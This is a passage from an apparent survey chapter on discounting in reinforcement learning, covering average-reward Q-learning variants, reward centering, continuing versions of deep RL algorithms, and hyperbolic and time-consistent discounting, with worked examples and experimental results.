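Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that, when the policy is stored as a table, the shortened update still reaches the highest possible discounted return, provided that the agent has some chance of starting in every state and some standard conditions hold. It can be faster or slower than the correct update, depending on how the discounted and undiscounted shares of visits differ. They proved no such guarantee for other kinds of policy, but showed that the error in the update's direction is at most a constant times 1 − γ.

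### Why leaving it out often helps

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary PPO with a version that restores γᵗ, using simulated robots and 12 combinations of environment and γ. The paper judged both versions by discounted return, which should favour the version with γᵗ restored. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12 combinations.

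Their explanation is that late steps help the neural network learn useful features, even when the rewards on those steps hardly count. To test this, they gave the policy network two outputs that shared its lower layers. The first chose the robot's actions and learned with weight γᵗ. The second learned with weight 1 − γᵗ and did not choose actions, so late steps could influence behaviour almost only through the shared layers. In all eight tasks where ordinary PPO had done better than PPO with the factor restored, the two-output version also improved on PPO with the factor restored. In five, it roughly matched ordinary PPO by the end of training.

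Zhang and colleagues then made the late steps misleading by reversing the sign of every reward after γᵗ fell below 0.05, which takes 59 steps at γ = 0.95. These later rewards barely affect the discounted return, but ordinary PPO gives full weight to the decisions that lead to them. It did much worse than both the version with γᵗ and the one with two outputs in 10 of the 12 tasks. Dropping the factor therefore helps when late steps require much the same behaviour as early ones, which is common in walking and running tasks but can't be assumed in every task.

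Most designers judge these robots by undiscounted score. With an evaluation discount of 1, the correct outer factor is 1 at every step, so leaving it out of the code causes no error, and the critic's discount introduces the bias. Zhang and colleagues found that PPO still did best with a critic discount below 1, partly because the returns were less noisy. To look for another cause, they trained a critic to predict undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps. This let them shorten the horizon without also reducing the noise passed on from each later prediction.

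A horizon shorter than the full episode usually worked best when the network learned only the horizons up to the one the agent used. When the network learned all horizons up to 1,024 steps regardless of which one the agent used, the longest was almost always among the best. The short horizon had helped by changing which features the critic's lower layers learned, and it lost that advantage once those layers were trained on every horizon.

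## Algorithms that maximise average reward

An average over an endless run doesn't change when a single step goes well or badly, so an agent that maximises average reward needs another number for comparing actions. Average-reward algorithms use the differential value, which is how much more reward a state yields than the policy's average rate r̄ would, summed over the future:

ṽ(s) = expected value of [(R₁ − r̄) + (R₂ − r̄) + (R₃ − r̄) + …]

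This sum can stay finite without discounting. As the influence of the starting state fades, the expected reward per step usually approaches r̄, so the later terms approach zero.

### A Bellman equation without γ

Taking the first term out of the sum gives the average-reward Bellman equation for a fixed policy. A second version describes the best behaviour, with r* as the highest average reward any policy can earn:

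ṽ(s) = expected value of [R − r̄ + ṽ(s′)]

q(s, a) = expected value of [R − r* + max q(s′, a′)]

In the task with two loops, r* is 0.4. Let v be the differential value of the fork. A lap on the left earns 1 and takes five steps, so going left is worth 1 − 5 × 0.4 + v = v − 1. Going right is worth 2 − 5 × 0.4 + v = v. Going right is better by 1, and the calculation contains no γ that could reverse this result.

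The equation also determines r*, because any value other than 0.4 leads to a contradiction. If r* were 0.3, for example, going right would be worth v + 0.5, so the fork's value, v, would have to equal v + 0.5.

But v could be any number, because adding a constant c to every differential value adds c to both sides of the equation and so gives another solution. In the discounted equation, the right-hand side would rise by only γc, so that equation has a single solution. The choice of constant doesn't affect behaviour, because it changes the value of every action by the same amount.

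Maximising average reward rather than discounted reward makes convergence harder to prove. If two sets of value estimates differ by c in every state, they still differ by c after an update, so the average-reward update is not a contraction. An algorithm has to estimate the optimal average reward, r*, from experience and keep its value estimates from drifting.

### R-learning, RVI Q-learning and differential Q-learning

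Anton Schwartz's R-learning, from 1993, keeps a table Q and a separate estimate r̄ of the reward rate. After each step the agent makes the first update below, and it makes the second only if it took the action it currently considers best:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

r̄ ← r̄ + β[R + max Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s, a′) − r̄]

The second update adds to each reward the change in the value of the agent's state. On the right loop, the first four of the five steps give no reward, but each brings the agent closer to the reward of 2 and so raises the value of its state by 0.4. On the fifth step, the agent receives the reward of 2 and the value of its state falls by 1.6. If the values are correct, every step therefore gives the same estimate of the reward rate, 0.4.

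Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, note that Schwartz gave no proof that R-learning converges. Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar supplied one in 2001 for a different algorithm, RVI Q-learning (RVI stands for relative value iteration). It has no separate estimate of the rate and calculates one from the table instead:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R − f(Q) + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

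The designer chooses the reference function f, which can be the value of one state-action pair, the largest value in the table or the mean of all values. At a solution f(Q) must equal r*, which fixes the missing constant. If f is the value of going right at the fork, that entry settles at 0.4 and the entry for going left settles at −0.6.

The choice of f affects the speed of learning. Wan and colleagues argue that a single reference pair should be one the agent visits often, but a designer may not know which pairs those are. In a maze, for example, they probably lie on the shortest paths to the goal, which the agent is supposed to find.

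Differential Q-learning, which Wan and colleagues introduced, goes back to a separate estimate of the rate and uses one error for both updates:

δ = R − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ

Here η is a positive constant that sets how quickly r̄ moves relative to the table. Unlike R-learning, the algorithm also updates r̄ after exploratory actions. Suppose the agent explores a poor action and gets a low reward. A running average of rewards would fall, even though the best policy's rate hasn't changed. The error δ, however, is measured against the value of that same action. Once the table reflects how poor the action is, δ averages zero and r̄ stays where it is.

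The convergence proof uses the link between the two updates. Every change in r̄ is η times a change in the table, so if both start at zero, r̄ always equals η times the sum of all the entries. Differential Q-learning is therefore a version of RVI Q-learning with that sum as its reference function. Abounadi's conditions generally exclude this function, and Wan and colleagues extended the proof to include it. (Other starting values amount to adding a constant to all rewards.)

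They proved that r̄ converges to r*, that the table converges to a solution of the Bellman equation, and that the resulting policy's average reward converges to r*. The proof assumes that values are stored in a table, that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that every state can be reached from every other, and that all state-action pairs are updated at comparable frequencies. It also assumes that the solution is unique up to a constant, which is false for some simple tasks. For example, suppose staying in either of two rooms gives a reward of 1 per step, and moving between them takes one step and gives a reward of −5. The Bellman equation then holds for any difference of up to 6 between the rooms' values.

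Wan and colleagues compared the algorithms on a queue for ten servers. Each customer has a priority of 1, 2, 4 or 8, which is also the reward for serving them, and the agent accepts or rejects whoever is at the front. Accepting everyone gives an average reward of about 2.2 per step, and the best policy gives about 2.7. Both algorithms typically reached about 2.6 within 80,000 steps, while still choosing a random action 10 per cent of the time.

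Differential Q-learning learned at about the same speed across a wide range of η. The speed of RVI Q-learning depended heavily on which of the 88 state-action pairs served as the reference. Accepting a high-priority customer when two servers were free worked well as the reference because it occurred often under the best policy. Pairs in which all ten servers were free worked badly because the agent rarely visited them.

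### Unique values and stable steps

Later work has brought the theory closer to what is known for discounting, mostly for the simpler problem of evaluating a fixed policy. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, remove the free constant by requiring the values to average zero over the states that the policy visits. Their method runs the policy in two independent copies of the environment. If the first copy is in state s and moves to s′, and the second is in state u, the agent makes two changes:

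V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + V(s′) − V(s)]

V(u) ← V(u) − α[R + V(s)]

On average, the second change subtracts the reward rate plus the mean value. The updates balance only when the mean value is zero, so the method always moves toward the same solution. The copies have to be independent because the correction multiplies two averages, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the quantities are uncorrelated.

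Tian and colleagues prove convergence both when values are stored in a table and when they are computed as weighted sums of features. Most earlier results either excluded tables or allowed the limit to differ from run to run. Their method needs a second copy of the environment, which is easy to create in a simulator but not in a factory. They also give a version that needs only one copy, but its guarantee requires more data when the problem is badly conditioned.

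Average-reward temporal difference learning is also sensitive to the step size. In *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning*, Kim, Cho and Laber (2025) evaluated a policy in a 100-state environment. The standard method learned slowly with step sizes below 0.2, and its estimates oscillated without improving at a step size of 1.8. To address this, they divide each step size β by 1 + β‖z‖², where z is a running record of the features of recently visited states. If z has length 1, a step size of 1.8 shrinks to 0.64, while 0.1 shrinks only to 0.09.

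Average reward also doesn't measure how much the reward varies from step to step. A policy that earns 1 on every step has the same average as one that alternates between 0 and 2. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, therefore developed algorithms that estimate the whole long-run distribution of the reward per step, whose mean is the average reward. A designer could use this distribution to tell such policies apart.

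### Actions of varying duration

If actions take different amounts of time, the natural objective is reward per unit of time. An algorithm from 1999 called SMART adapts R-learning to this case by charging each action for the time it takes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R − ρτ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here τ is the action's duration and ρ is the estimated reward per unit of time, which SMART calculates as total reward divided by total time. Suppose ρ is 0.5 per second and two actions lead to the same state. One earns 3 in ten seconds, so it contributes 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. The other earns 1 in two seconds, so it contributes 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 and is the better choice. A discounting agent would need a separate rule for adjusting γ to each duration.

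SMART's estimate of ρ weights old and new data equally, so it reacts slowly when conditions change. A later variant, Relaxed-SMART, divides a moving average of rewards by a moving average of durations. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging the rates of individual actions with a harmonic mean, modified to allow zero and negative rewards. The paper compares this to averaging speeds. A car that covers the same distance twice, first at 20 km/h and then at 40 km/h, averages about 27 km/h rather than the arithmetic mean of 30 km/h.

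The comparison works because the two distances are equal, but rewards usually differ in size. If an agent takes two actions that last one second each and earn 10 and 1, it has earned 11 in two seconds, or 5.5 per second, but the harmonic mean is about 1.8. Shtossel and colleagues themselves define the objective as total reward divided by total time, which SMART's formula matches when conditions are stable.

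The case for the algorithm rests on its performance when conditions change. In a two-state test where rewards and durations drifted, it chose the action that was better in the long run far more often than either of the algorithms it was compared with. But in the hardest versions, that action became the better one only after training had ended, so the algorithm's success there may reflect a bias towards that action rather than a better estimate of ρ. In simulated Bitcoin trading, it had no advantage when durations were random, but it usually did best when larger rewards took longer to arrive.

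### Reward centering

A discounting agent can also subtract the average reward. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, show why this helps by splitting the discounted value of a state into three parts, using a result that David Blackwell published in 1962:

v(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

The discounted value of a state is the sum of three parts. The first is the average reward, r̄, multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and is the same in every state. The second is the differential value, and the third is an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches one. The first part arises because subtracting r̄ from every reward lowers the discounted return by r̄/(1 − γ), leaving a discounted sum of differences from the average.

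As the previous section showed, the term r̄/(1 − γ) ranks policies by average reward. It does not help choose between actions under a single policy, because it adds the same amount to the value of every state and action.

A state's discounted value is the sum of r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the average reward and γ is the discount factor, and a "centered" value. Naik and colleagues illustrate this split with three states in a ring. Moving from A to B earns 3, while moving from B to C and from C back to A earns nothing, so the average reward is 1.

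| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.9 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| Differential value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

(In a strict cycle like this one, the running total of differences never settles. From A it goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on, and the differential value is the long-run average of that sequence, which is 1.)

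At γ = 0.99, the values of A and B are around 100 and differ by about 2. If a neural network underestimates A by 1 per cent and overestimates B by 1 per cent, the difference between its estimates vanishes. The same percentage errors in the centered values would hardly matter. At γ = 0.999, the discounted values would be around 1,000 and would still differ by about 2.

The agent has to estimate r̄ as it learns. Simple centering keeps a running average of the rewards. Value-based centering borrows the update from differential Q-learning and moves r̄ in proportion to the error

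δ = R − r̄ + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

At γ = 1 this is differential Q-learning. Discounted and average-reward Q-learning then differ only in the value of one setting.

Simple centering works well when the agent learns about the policy it is following, but can fail when it learns about one policy from another's behaviour. Naik and colleagues tested this on a row of seven states, with a reward of 7 for leaving at the right end and 1 for leaving at the left. The policy under evaluation moved left or right with equal probability and earned 0.25 per step. When the data came from an agent that moved right 70 per cent of the time, simple centering estimated the average reward, r̄, at about 0.5. An error of k in r̄ shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the values were about 25 too low. Without centering, they would have been offset upward by 25. The value-based estimate of r̄ stayed much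 closer to 0.25.

Value-based centering also leaves part of the offset in place. If the table of state values starts at zero, it removes a fraction ηn/(1 − γ + ηn) of the mean value, where n is the number of states. With 10 states, η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it removes 99 per cent.

The main experiment used the queue for ten servers. Naik and colleagues recorded the size of the values Q-learning had learned for the states it visited near the end of training.

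| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.8 | 13 | 27 | 268 | 1,434 |
| Q-learning with centered rewards | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

A policy that earns about 2.6 per step has an average discounted value of about 2,600 at γ = 0.999. The uncentered agent's estimate had reached only 1,434, so it was probably still learning the offset when training stopped. This agent performed worse at high values of γ. The centered agent performed as well or better at every γ, and for a wide range of η its performance kept improving as γ increased to 1.

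Centering also makes the agent less sensitive to a constant added to all rewards. In a continuing task, adding a constant c leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but shifts discounted values by c/(1 − γ). In the queue task, adding constants from −8 to 8 substantially changed the uncentered agent's learning but made almost no difference to the centered agent's. Naik and colleagues found similar patterns in three other small continuing tasks, including one in which a neural network learned to balance a pendulum.

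A designer shouldn't center rewards in an episodic task. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the average reward is −1 and every centered reward is zero, so reaching the goal no longer improves the agent's return.

Centering makes it easier to change γ during training. An agent that has learned the ring of three states at γ = 0.9 has a centered value of 1.07 for A. To switch to 0.99, it can add the new offset of 100 and start from 101.07, close to the true value of 101.01. An uncentered agent would start from 11.07. Naik and colleagues suggest using a low γ while the agent is uncertain and a higher one later, much like the schedules described earlier, but they leave such algorithms to future work.

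Centering removes one reason for keeping γ low, but it does not change which policy is best at a given γ. Subtracting the same number from every reward lowers all policies' discounted values equally, so a centered agent with γ = 0.8 would still choose the left loop.

### Average-reward versions of deep algorithms

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, adapted TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm and forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their version, ATRPO, works in four steps:

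1. The agent follows its current policy for a while and averages the rewards to estimate r̄.
2. A critic learns differential values instead of discounted ones.
3. The agent computes the errors R − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s) and combines them into advantage estimates with an average-reward version of generalised advantage estimation.
4. It updates the policy with the usual TRPO rule.

Averaging the observed rewards is enough here because the data comes from the policy that the agent is improving. Ma and colleagues adapted PPO to average reward in the same year.

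SAC needs a different estimate of the average reward because it reuses data that older versions of its policy collected. RVI-SAC (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) therefore uses a moving average of the output of RVI Q-learning's reference function.

According to *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025), these papers tested their algorithms on continuing versions of standard simulated robot tasks and reported better performance than the original discounted algorithms. These results don't establish that the change of objective was responsible, because an average-reward algorithm subtracts r̄ from the rewards as well as setting γ to 1. The queue experiment shows that subtracting r̄ can improve learning even when γ stays below 1. A discounted algorithm with centered rewards would be a fairer baseline.

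The study by Wan and colleagues allows that comparison. They built 21 continuing tasks, 15 with simulated robots and 6 from Atari games, and tested five algorithms that normally use discounting: DQN, PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG, an older relative of TD3. They judged all five algorithms by average reward.

Value-based centering improved or maintained performance across the tasks. On the 15 robot tasks, the average gain, measured relative to a random policy, was 51 per cent for DDPG, 22 for TD3, 158 for SAC and 9 for PPO. The SAC figure comes mostly from one swimming task in which the uncentered agent barely learned anything. Without that task, SAC's average gain is 7 per cent. DQN gained 11 per cent on average in the Atari games.

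Without centering, adding 100 to every reward made DDPG and TD3 perform worse than a random policy in Ant, a four-legged walking task. The performance of the centered versions changed by about 5 per cent or less.

### What happens without resets

Robot simulations usually return the robot to a starting position after a fall or a fixed number of steps. In five of their tasks, Wan and colleagues removed these resets. They then reintroduced random resets at three low rates, from one in 100 steps to one in 10,000. The table gives the percentage improvement at the best of the three rates, again relative to a random policy.

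| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| Standing up | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Walking on four legs | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |
| Reaching for a target | – | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Pushing an object | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

(DDPG has no figure for reaching because it did worse than a random policy without resets.)

There seem to be two causes. In the standing task, a robot trained with DDPG stayed in a low position for long periods and didn't explore enough to find a way out. A reset would have moved it. In the swimming task, the measured angle of the robot's front segment drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the network kept receiving inputs unlike any it had received before. Wan and colleagues converted the angle to the equivalent angle within one turn, without changing the robot or the water. Performance rose by 347 per cent for TD3 and by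 more than 1,000 per cent for DDPG and SAC.

Even when resets remain, treating the task as continuing can change what the agent learns. With SAC and a penalty of 10 per reset, a humanoid robot earned 8.0 per step when the algorithm counted rewards after a reset, and 6.2 when it treated each fall as the end of an episode. But the first method needed 164 resets in 10,000 steps, compared with about one for the second, because the robot learned a fast way of moving that often ended in a fall. In a separate comparison, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the resets from 215 to 2, with almost no loss of reward before the penalty was subtracted. The robot could therefore have stayed upright with little loss of reward, but the algorithm hadn't found a way to do so when the penalty was low.

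Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) met the same problem with a one-legged hopping robot in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*. They trained a continuing version of SAC that centers rewards but still discounts them. It earned more reward per step than ordinary SAC in most runs by having the robot dive forward, fall, be put back on its foot and dive again.

The original reward includes a bonus of 1 for each step without a fall. A robot that falls in an episodic task loses the bonus for all the remaining steps, but in a continuing task it loses the bonus for only one step, so falling every 50 steps lowers its average reward by only 0.02 per step. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the bonus and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. Continuing SAC then did as well as ordinary SAC and was less sensitive to γ, especially when γ was near one. A designer who switches from episodes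 to average reward may therefore also have to change the rewards.

Farrahi and Mahmood then removed only the resets that occur after a fixed time. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a series of targets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often stopped moving or got stuck at the limit of a joint. Normalising the critic's hidden layers restored performance in simulation. So did a rule that makes the policy more random whenever the average reward over the last 100 steps is no higher than over the 100 before. On a real robot arm, the randomness rule worked in the single run reported, while normalising the layers led to emergency stops every time they tried it. Both remedies act on exploration, which switching from discounted to average reward wouldn't improve by itself.

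### Very high discount factors with centered rewards

Wan and colleagues also raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, with and without centering, and to 1 with centering. At γ = 1, the centered algorithms are average-reward algorithms. The table shows some of the percentage changes in final performance from the same algorithm at γ = 0.99.

| Task and algorithm | γ = 0.999, not centered | γ = 0.999, centered | γ = 1, centered |
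|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking, with resets, DDPG | −75 | −3 | −3 |
| Humanoid walking, with resets, SAC | −68 | −9 | −10 |
| Humanoid walking, with resets, PPO | −42 | −7 | −9 |
| Four-legged walking, no resets, TD3 | −60 | −66 | −53 |
| Four-legged walking, no resets, SAC | −41 | −41 | −48 |
| Humanoid standing up, no resets, SAC | −56 | −51 | −54 |

Centering removed most of the damage in the tasks with resets but very little of it in these tasks without them. In the small tasks that Naik and colleagues used, by contrast, performance held up as γ approached one. Wan and colleagues point out that no algorithm solved the hardest tasks without resets even at γ = 0.99, and suggest that a longer horizon made them harder still. Centering also doesn't reduce the random noise in the rewards, because it only subtracts a constant from each one, so noise still accumulates over a longer horizon.

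The last column compares the average-reward objective directly with discounting, with centered rewards in both cases. Moving from γ = 0.99 to γ = 1 changed the average reward by between −17 and +6 per cent across the four algorithms and the five robot tasks with resets after falls. The mean change was about −2 per cent, and PPO accounted for nearly all of the loss. On average, therefore, algorithms that maximised average reward earned no more of it than algorithms with a horizon of 100 steps.

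These tasks may be poorly suited to showing a benefit from average-reward algorithms. When a robot is walking, it usually becomes clear within 100 steps whether a movement was a mistake, so the best policy at γ = 0.99 is probably close to the one with the highest average reward. An average-reward algorithm could help more in a task like the fifty-step version of the two loops, where γ has to exceed about 0.986 before the agent chooses the better route.

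## Hyperbolic discounting and learning over several horizons

At γ = 0.99, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's remaining weight by 1 per cent, whether the reward is one step away or a thousand. Some researchers think a single constant rate is too restrictive. People and animals seem to discount the near future more steeply than the far future, and an agent that doesn't know how dangerous its environment is has a reason to do the same. A practical reason to use several rates is that a neural network may learn more by predicting returns at many values of γ than at only one.

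In a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, people said they valued $15 immediately as much as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. For an exponential discounter, these answers imply yearly rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), and with t in years the same answers imply a k of 4, 3 and 1.9. The hyperbola fits better because k varies less than the yearly rate, though it still falls by about half. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that monkeys, rats and pigeons also discount hyperbolically.

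### An unknown hazard rate

A known, constant chance of ending gives exponential discounting, as the section on the task view explained. In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens when the agent doesn't know the chance. If the hazard rate is λ per unit of time, the probability of surviving until time t is e^(−λt), which is γ to the power t with γ = e^(−λ). Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that the density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Its overall probability of surviving until t is the average of e^(−λt) over those beliefs:

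S(t) = ∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ

S(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

S(t) = (1/k) · 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The integrals run from zero to infinity, and the last line uses the fact that e^(−aλ) integrates to 1/a.

The average falls slowly at long delays because nearly all the remaining weight comes from the possibility that λ is low. If λ is high, the agent is very unlikely to survive that long. With k = 0.05 per step, a reward 20 steps away has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.37 if the agent knew that the hazard rate was exactly 0.05. At 200 steps, the weights are 0.09 and 0.00005.

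Other beliefs about the hazard rate produce other discount curves. If the agent considers every rate between 0 and k equally likely, the weight at delay t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). Fedus and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes. If each episode has a hidden hazard rate, drawn from Sozou's distribution at the start, every policy's expected undiscounted reward equals its hyperbolically discounted reward in the same environment without the hazard.

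### Reversals between problems and reversals over time

Fedus and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow, and then offers the same choice with both payments delayed by a year. The table gives the present values for k = 0.2 per day.

| | $1 million | $1.1 million, one day later |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier payment due today | $1,000,000 | $916,667 |
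| Earlier payment due in 365 days | $13,514 | $14,825 |

The hyperbolic discounter takes the smaller sum when it is available today, but prefers the larger sum when both are a year away. Its preference switches when the earlier payment is five days away, at which point both options are worth $500,000 to it. An exponential discounter prefers the larger sum if γ is above 0.909 per day and the smaller sum if γ is below that, whatever the delay.

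These are two choices made on the same day. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that economists also use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean changing one's mind about a single choice as it approaches. Their example comes from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, they become inclined to put the work off.

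Sozou's model explains the first kind of reversal but predicts the opposite of the second. As an agent survives to time t, its average estimate of the hazard rate falls from k to k/(1 + kt). In the example with the stranger, a year of survival lowers the estimate from 0.2 per day to 0.0027. When the $1 million becomes available, the agent considers one more day's wait nearly safe and still prefers the $1.1 million. It would switch to the $1 million only if it restarted the hyperbola from zero every day, ignoring what it had learned by surviving.

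Dasgupta and Maskin instead explain changes of mind by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They describe a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 5, while the blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen on day 10. Each fruit has a 5 per cent chance of ripening early on each day before its due date, which adds up to 25 per cent for the raspberries and 50 per cent for the blackberries. Crows may also eat the fruit first, at a hazard rate of 0.1 per day.

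At the start, the raspberries are worth 6.5 to the bird and the blackberries 7.0, so it watches the blackberries. If neither fruit has ripened or disappeared after four days, the raspberries are worth 9.1 and the blackberries 8.75, so the bird does better to switch. Waiting has brought both due dates closer, but it has also reduced the chance of early ripening, and that chance was worth more for the larger reward.

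The switch raises the bird's expected payoff, so it is not a mistake. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution fitted animals' urges to typical situations like this one, and that these urges can mislead an animal when payoffs arrive on an unusual schedule, as they may in a laboratory. A reversal in an experiment therefore doesn't establish that an animal discounts each reward by 1/(1 + kt).

### Which discount functions are time-consistent

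An agent is time-consistent if it never wants to depart from its earlier plan merely because time has passed. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent rule. The reasoning resembles Koopmans's argument from stationarity. The agent will always keep to its choice between two future rewards as they draw nearer only if the ratio of their weights stays the same, which requires the weights to be powers of a single γ.

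Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the weights change with the agent's age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in all environments exactly when

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

where α(k) is a number that depends on the agent's age but not on the reward's date. In other words, the agent may rescale all its weights as it ages, but must keep the ratios between future dates fixed.

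| Discount function | Weight at time k of a reward at time t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t − k) | Yes |
| Hyperbola restarted at each step | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Hyperbola from a fixed date | 1/(1 + κt) | Yes |
| Constant horizon H | 1 if t − k is below H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 if t is below m, otherwise 0 | Yes |

The constant κ plays the role of k in the earlier formula. The hyperbola measured from a fixed date describes an agent that learns from its own survival, as in Sozou's model. This agent looks further ahead as it ages, because its weights fall more slowly at later dates. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a function that also combines time consistency with a growing horizon.

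The constant horizon can lose the agent the most reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. With a constant horizon of two steps, the agent weighs rewards on the current and next steps equally and ignores later ones. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, where the reward is slightly larger, so it never stops and receives nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 plans to stop at the third step and does so.

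Programs that play chess-like games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also have a constant horizon. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious failures of this kind seem rare in these programs, presumably because few games reward such postponement. They also prove that an agent whose weights are slightly inconsistent, for example because of rounding errors, loses only a little as judged by its own initial standard.

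### What an agent can do if it foresees a reversal

An agent that expects to change its mind can try to bind itself in advance. If the agent in the earlier example restarts its hyperbola every day, it will take the $1 million when that sum becomes available. A year beforehand, however, it values the later payment at $1,311 more than the earlier one, so it would pay up to that amount immediately for a contract that removes the earlier option. Dasgupta and Maskin mention savers who put money into Christmas accounts that they can't easily draw on, and pigeons that learned to commit themselves to a larger, later reward.

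If no such commitment is available, the agent can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Each self controls one step and has its own weights, and the agent works backwards from the last decision. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the first self weights the rewards on three successive steps by 2, 1 and 2. It can stop for a reward of 4, or continue for a reward of 1 and leave the next choice to the second self:

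| Reward sequence | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 (stop) | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 (continue) | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 (continue) | 9 | 6 |

The second self weights the last two rewards by 3 and 1, so it would choose the sequence 1, 3, 0. A naive first self would continue, hoping for 9, and end up with 5, while a first self that foresees the second self's choice would stop and get 8.

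Lattimore and Hutter prove that under their assumptions there is always at least one plan that no single self has a reason to change, but there may be several. In the stopping problem, one such plan is to stop on odd-numbered steps, which yields 1/2, and another is to stop on even-numbered steps, which yields 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason for designers to give agents time-consistent discount functions.

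### Building hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Temporal-difference learning can't use hyperbolic weights directly, because it relies on a recursion that only powers of γ provide. Fedus and colleagues get round this by writing the hyperbola as an average of exponentials:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ γ^(kt) dγ, with γ running from 0 to 1

For k = 1 this says that the average of γ over the interval is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and so on. The same average works for values. For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is the average of its exponentially discounted values, and ordinary methods can learn each of these. An equivalent formula keeps the discount factors as they are and gives each one a weight:

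Q_hyperbolic(s, a) = ∫ w(γ) · Q_γ(s, a) dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) · γ^(1/k − 1)

Other choices of w produce other discount functions, such as the one for a hazard rate that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and k.

A program can learn only a limited number of values, so it replaces the integral with a sum, whose accuracy depends on the discount factors chosen. Ten evenly spaced discount factors from 0.05 to 0.95 give a weight of 0.3325 at a delay of 2, close to the correct 1/3 for k = 1. At a delay of 100 they give 0.0006 instead of 0.0099, because almost all the weight at long delays comes from discount factors above 0.95. Fedus and colleagues therefore place more of them near one, up to a maximum that keeps learning stable.

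In the deep version, a neural network turns the screen image into a set of features, and a small separate output layer for each γ uses them to estimate action values. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of these estimates. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish (2009) had already used a similar collection of agents, each with its own γ, to model hyperbolic discounting in animals.

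The method has two restrictions. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks whose episodes end. The formula also assumes that all the averaged values belong to the same policy. If each output learns by ordinary Q-learning, it estimates the value of the policy that is best for its own γ, so the average can be higher than the value any single policy could achieve.

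### Pathworld

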